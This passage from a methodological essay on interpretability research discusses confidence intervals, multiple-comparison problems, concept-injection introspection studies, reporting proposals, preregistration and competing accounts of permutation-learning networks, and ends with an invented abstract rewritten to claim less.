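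The sign also depends on how the researchers trained the probe. In an earlier experiment, they trained it only on the preposition, and predictability had a negative effect in all four models. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the coefficient was −0.14 in that experiment and 0.14 in the later one, and both intervals exclude zero. The probes recognised "up" in at least 97% of held-out cases, so poor training is not the explanation. That accuracy is a positive control for recognising the word, but it does not show that the score measures storage.

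The paper concludes that frequency and predictability drive storage in all the models, and that the effect of predictability grows with scale. The conclusion about frequency is well supported. But among the three models that share training data, the effect of predictability does not grow steadily with size in either experiment. The effect is much stronger in OLMo, but as the researchers acknowledge, this could come from its data rather than its size. Each model also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between sizes may be differences between runs.

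The same study also shows how a "marginal" result can be stated more strongly later in a paper. In the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, the researchers describe the effect of predictability as negative with an interval that "marginally includes zero", because 94.5% of the probability lies below zero. They also call the effect of frequency marginally positive, with 91.0% above zero. A 95% interval excludes zero only when at least 97.5% of the probability lies on one side, so these results correspond roughly to two-sided p-values of 0.11 and 0.18. In the discussion, the researchers drop the qualification, describe frequency's relationship as positive, and offer an explanation for it.

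That explanation draws on the results for other layers, where the effect of frequency starts negative and becomes positive only near the end of the encoder. A table of final-layer results alone would not have shown this change.

### Showing the whole grid

Results from a handful of models are clearest in a plot with one row per model, showing each estimate and its interval, with a line at zero and shading over the range of effects considered negligible. Readers can then see which models show an effect, which show that any effect is negligible, and which have estimates too imprecise to tell. Grouping the rows by model family shows whether similar results come from closely related models.

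A plot of results by layer should have one curve per model, with an interval around each. If the models have different numbers of layers, the horizontal axis should show depth as a share of the total. For large grids, such as 1,024 attention heads, a heat map of the estimates works well if a second heat map shows their standard errors. All panels should use the same colour scale, since separate scales can make a correlation of 0.05 in one model look as strong as 0.50 in another.

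Many papers leave non-significant cells blank or show only stars for significance. A blank cell looks like zero, but its estimate may be nearly as large as a significant neighbour's. Cells that the researchers did not compute, or where the analysis failed, should look different from cells with small effects. If the effects are in units that differ between models, as raw probe scores can be, researchers should first divide each model's effects by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

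### Concept injection across many models

The introspection experiments are hard to combine because they differ in almost everything a grid should hold constant. Ferrara scored yes-or-no answers about altered computations, the Llama replication required four criteria to be met at once, and *Latent Introspection* changed the prompt. A tally of the models that "can introspect" would count models judged by different standards.

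*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used the same design to test six models that process images and text, and reported whether a model detected an injection separately from whether it named the concept. Because an injected concept can leak into the answer, the study also compared how often models named the concept when asked about their thoughts with how often they named it under the injection alone. Among the models that followed the comparison prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts. The main test produced three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

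Gemma's rate of correct reports depended heavily on the injection layer. On the 50 concepts used to choose the settings, it was zero at layer 21, 16% at layer 29 and 38% at layer 37. A study that injected only at layer 21 would have found a null result. The 38% is probably too high because it is the best result of a search, so the researchers used 150 other concepts for the main comparison.

Even a positive result may not demonstrate introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. The paper concludes that success at detecting injections may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In that case, part of the disagreement between studies would come from differences in how well each ruled out this simpler ability.

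In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies. Shiller also tested how far other explanations could account for the results, and examined whether models give wrong answers because they tend to deny having mental states. Such denials could hide a real ability to introspect. A general tendency to say yes after an injection could also make models appear to have this ability when they don't.

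Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine internally, and Shiller argues that researchers with access to them should now show that those models really are different. It is reasonable to expect those researchers to provide the evidence, but a null result in open-weight models cannot establish that other models lack the ability.

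## What a paper should state and how a reader can check it

Readers can judge a null result or a claim about which layer is best only if the paper states how many layers the researchers searched, what they resampled and which analyses they had planned. No one appears to have published a count of how often interpretability papers report confidence intervals, corrections for multiple tests, several seeds or null results.

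A patching result supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, for example that the patch does not activate a pathway that is normally idle. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They picked the papers by hand and do not offer the result as an estimate for the whole field. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had one.

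Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, checked five papers that switch off one sparse autoencoder feature and measure how much the model's output changes. None stated at which token the researchers measured the change. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, each with one setting changed, and two of them agreed on the token for an average of only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B. Disagreement between autoencoders about particular features made up 7.6% of the variance when each used its own tokens, and was indistinguishable from zero when all six used the same ones. An earlier version of the paper concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after controlling for the token.

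Three papers have counted how often confidence intervals and hypothesis tests appear in other parts of machine learning. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found the phrase "confidence interval" in 11 of 194 papers accepted by a large conference in 2017, and a term for a hypothesis test in another 11. The review *NIPS* (2018) found confidence intervals in 32% of papers and formal tests against a baseline in 3%. In *Typed Decision Models* (2026), 15 of 27 papers gave intervals or tests for their main results. The samples differ too much to establish a trend.

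### Proposals for common practice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a reporting workflow. For the concreteness probe, it would require the researcher to state:

- the target, such as how a model processes nouns in Wikipedia sentences, and which questions the explanation should answer
- the admissible explanations, such as a single direction at one layer
- the fit, meaning how much error remains with the best admissible explanation, and whether others fit equally well
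- the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices
- the null models that the result beat
- the scope, including whether the claim is descriptive or causal and which alternatives remain open

Researchers do not need to write any of this in formal notation. The workflow does not stop them from choosing a list of candidates that favours one explanation, but readers who can see the list can treat it as an assumption.

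Other proposals focus on causal claims. Lin and Liu propose that the abstract state whether a claim is causal and what supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions, say how the researchers tested each one or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that researchers often merge, such as whether a model uses a component and what the component does. It gives the example of zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to that region, so the immediate effect partly reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain.

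*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) sets out a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate, which requires new experiments. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on models created afterward, then intervenes on the proposed mechanism with controls, and finally tests the claim under new conditions without retuning anything. Bugaud applied the pipeline to small recurrent networks in which some internal dimensions do not respond to the input. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, the interventions had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thresholds fixed in advance rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. This last result is especially useful to a reader because it includes the number of hypotheses tried and shows that the thresholds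 could reject some of them.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose changing how review works by creating a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a single figure at any time. Guidelines would come from these discussions. Software would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and warn followers if any of these failed.

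One proposal for an auditing platform includes an example audit of an invented study, which examines a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions. The study's prompts are sound and its main plots replicate, but it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. Auditors need the code and data to find such an error, which is a good argument for releasing them. The proposed platform has no users yet.

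| Proposal | What it requires | Where it applies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Target, admissible explanations, fit, uncertainty, nulls, scope | Work that tests a hypothesis | Null models and resampling |
| Lin and Liu | Causal assumptions and what follows if they fail | Papers with causal claims | Writing, and some tests of assumptions |
| Hu and colleagues | Separate evidence for each step from measurement to mechanism | Claims about mechanisms | Further interventions |
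| Bugaud | Blind predictions, controlled interventions, transfer without retuning | Claims about populations of models | Training many models |
| Lan and colleagues | A public record of replications and criticism | Published and unfinished work | Reviewers' time |

### Fixing a choice in advance

Exploratory work looks for hypotheses, and confirmatory work tests a hypothesis on data that weren't used to form it. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before seeing the data, so that readers can tell the two apart. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting the practice to machine learning, where researchers often make decisions after seeing the data and unintentionally reuse test data.

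Held-out data do not prevent every such problem, because a researcher can switch to an easier prediction goal before using the test data. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts the number of re-posts accounts for only about 35% of the variation, but one that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do. Registering the goal would make the switch visible, but would not ensure that the goal was a good one.

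A researcher can run a whole experiment on a downloadable language model before registering the plan for it. The registration date is therefore little evidence that the plan came first, unless the test uses data that the researcher could not have seen by that date. Clinical trials have less of this problem because researchers can register the plan before any patients are treated, when the data do not yet exist.

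If a researcher tries many versions of an analysis and there is no real effect to find, one version may still be significant at 0.05 by chance. If the researcher then registers that version and reruns it on the same prompts, it will be significant again, but on new prompts it has only a 5% chance of being significant. Another person could write the new prompts, or the researcher could use a random number published after registration to select them from a large collection. Testing a claim about models in general requires models trained or released after registration, as in Bugaud's experiment.

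Queries take little compute, which also makes it easy to keep testing until a result looks good. He et al. registered a budget of interventions with each claim and showed that a small pilot can predict how large the budget needs to be. A claim can remain undecided when the budget runs out, and halving the share of undecided claims takes about four times the budget. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each trial as a random draw of an input and an intervention, and its guarantees hold no matter when the researcher stops. The results depend on how the researcher draws the interventions, so the plan also has to specify the sampling method.

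A preregistered plan is useful mainly because it lets readers check that a paper describes everything the researchers did. It may not help them judge whether a test was severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if the hypothesis were false. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does not improve this judgment, because severity depends on the test, the result and the inference, whether or not anyone specified the inference beforehand. This argument is reasonable when the paper's description is complete.

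### Three accounts of one small network

Lan and colleagues base their case for audits on a disagreement about networks with one hidden layer. The networks learn to combine two permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs, and researchers can test them all.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that a network trained to compose permutations represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found instead that neurons track sets of permutations, such as all those that put item 5 in position 1. Knowing which of the 25 such sets contain a permutation is enough to identify it.

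Stander and colleagues argued that their account fitted most of the evidence for matrix multiplication equally well, and they could not replicate the rest. They also tested their account by intervening on 128 networks. For example, their account implies that a neuron's negative values should be as useful a signal as its positive ones, although the network discards the negative ones. When they changed the network to use absolute values, its already tiny error fell further, which the matrix multiplication account does not predict.

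*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that two earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. It proposed an account that implies both teams' observations, and tested it by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised network's. The real network must be right wherever the idealised network prefers the right answer by more than that difference. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be weak.

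For all 100 networks, the account based on sets of permutations gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0%. The new account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks, and many of these turned out to deviate from the account. Wu and colleagues caution that a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an account, because the proof may give a lower bound than necessary.

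They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the account based on sets of permutations could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Such results are therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have shown that it was wrong.

The main problem with the two earlier accounts was that each team claimed to have explained more than it had. Lan and colleagues call the accounts incomparable because of methodological inconsistencies, but all three teams used the same task and essentially the same architecture, and Wu and colleagues worked out exactly how the two sets of observations relate.

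Chughtai, Chan and Nanda left open how the network multiplies the matrices, and they could have stated the scope of their evidence, which covered what neurons represent but not the full computation. Listing the unresolved alternatives might have kept two partial descriptions from appearing to contradict each other. Running the interventions on a null model, a network where the account was known to be false, would have shown how weakly a pass supported the account.

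More of the usual statistics would have changed little, because Stander and colleagues already had 128 networks and every possible input. Reporting rules would not have supplied the missing mathematics. It is also unclear how much a discussion platform would have added, since Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for encouraging them not to hold back.

### Objections to common standards

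The permutation networks give some support to the view that interpretability needs better methods more than statistics, since a new method revealed what earlier accounts had left out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that many improved methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. Reporting can also reveal where a method needs fixing. Noël's problem took one line of code to correct, but nobody could see it while papers left out the token.

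Early standards may also discourage new ideas, and the proposals make allowances for this. The dead-salmon workflow exempts exploratory work, Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims, and Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. These allowances are sensible as long as researchers state in the abstract that their work is exploratory. Otherwise, later papers may cite a hypothesis as a finding.

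A paper needs a baseline even if it judges an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, as some researchers would. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, partly random autoencoders were as good as trained ones at making targeted changes to a model's output. Success at a task is good evidence that a tool works, but much weaker evidence that the explanation behind it is true.

Checklists can give false assurance. The NeurIPS conference has authors answer whether their paper reports suitable error bars, and Trott answered yes with a two-sentence justification, but readers cannot learn from such an answer what the error bars cover. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), a study of pairs of models, intervals from resampling models were two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs. Either kind would satisfy a checklist. The paper states which it uses and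 discloses that the small sets of film reviews in its original run were all positive. Lan and colleagues accept that a study can pass an audit and still be wrong, and Hu and colleagues intend their principles to be used repeatedly as evidence accumulates rather than ticked off once.

The computation needed to repeat an experiment depends on the claim. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes little computation even for a large model, and resampling can reuse stored activations. Most researchers cannot retrain a large model several times, so claims about a training method will often rest on one run. A paper can state that it used one run and limit its conclusion to the resulting model.

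### An abstract before and after

The following abstract is invented:

> Language models distinguish concrete from abstract words. We show that a 32-layer model represents concreteness in layer 14. Across 6,000 sentences containing 240 nouns, a probe predicts human ratings (r = 0.41, 95% CI 0.39 to 0.43, p < 0.001). The result is robust to controls and holds across models. Removing the concreteness direction significantly reduces accuracy on questions about word meaning (p = 0.03), which shows that the model uses concreteness when it reasons.

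| A paper should state | In this abstract | How a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | Overstated ("uses", "reasons") | Match each verb to an experiment |
| What the result beat | Missing | Look for the score of a null model |
| Number of independent observations | Unclear (240 or 6,000) | Work backwards from the interval |
| Other explanations tested | No control named | Compare estimates before and after each control |
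| Size of the search | Missing | Count layers, prompts and settings in the methods and code |
| What was fixed in advance | Missing | Find the plan and ask whether the test data were new |
| Effect size and interval for every claim | Missing for the removal and the other models | Look for results given only as p-values |
| What failed or remains open | Missing | Check that every model in the methods appears in the results |

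A reader can infer the unit of analysis from the width of the confidence interval. For a correlation of 0.41, an interval of 0.39 to 0.43 requires about 6,000 independent observations, so the researchers must have treated each sentence as an observation. If they had used the 240 nouns instead, the interval would be 0.30 to 0.51.

A better version, with invented results for the missing analyses, might read:

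> We tested whether a linear probe can predict the concreteness of nouns from the activations of a 32-layer language model. We averaged activations over 25 sentences for each of 240 nouns, chose the best layer on 120 nouns and scored it on the other 120. We registered this analysis before collecting activations for the second set. The correlation with human ratings was 0.31 (95% CI 0.14 to 0.46), or 0.22 (0.04 to 0.39) after we adjusted for word frequency and length in letters and tokens. Of 100 copies of the model with trained embeddings but random layers, three had an adjusted correlation at least as high (p = 0.04). In three other models, the adjusted correlations were 0.19, 0.05 and −0.02, each with a margin of error of about 0.18, so we do not know whether the result generalises. In an exploratory analysis, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy on questions about word meaning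 by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for random directions. The difference of 0.4 points (−1.8 to 2.6) does not establish that the model uses this information.

This version is much longer and claims less, but it gives another researcher enough information to plan a replication. For example, detecting a correlation half the size of the adjusted one with 90% power would require about 870 new nouns.
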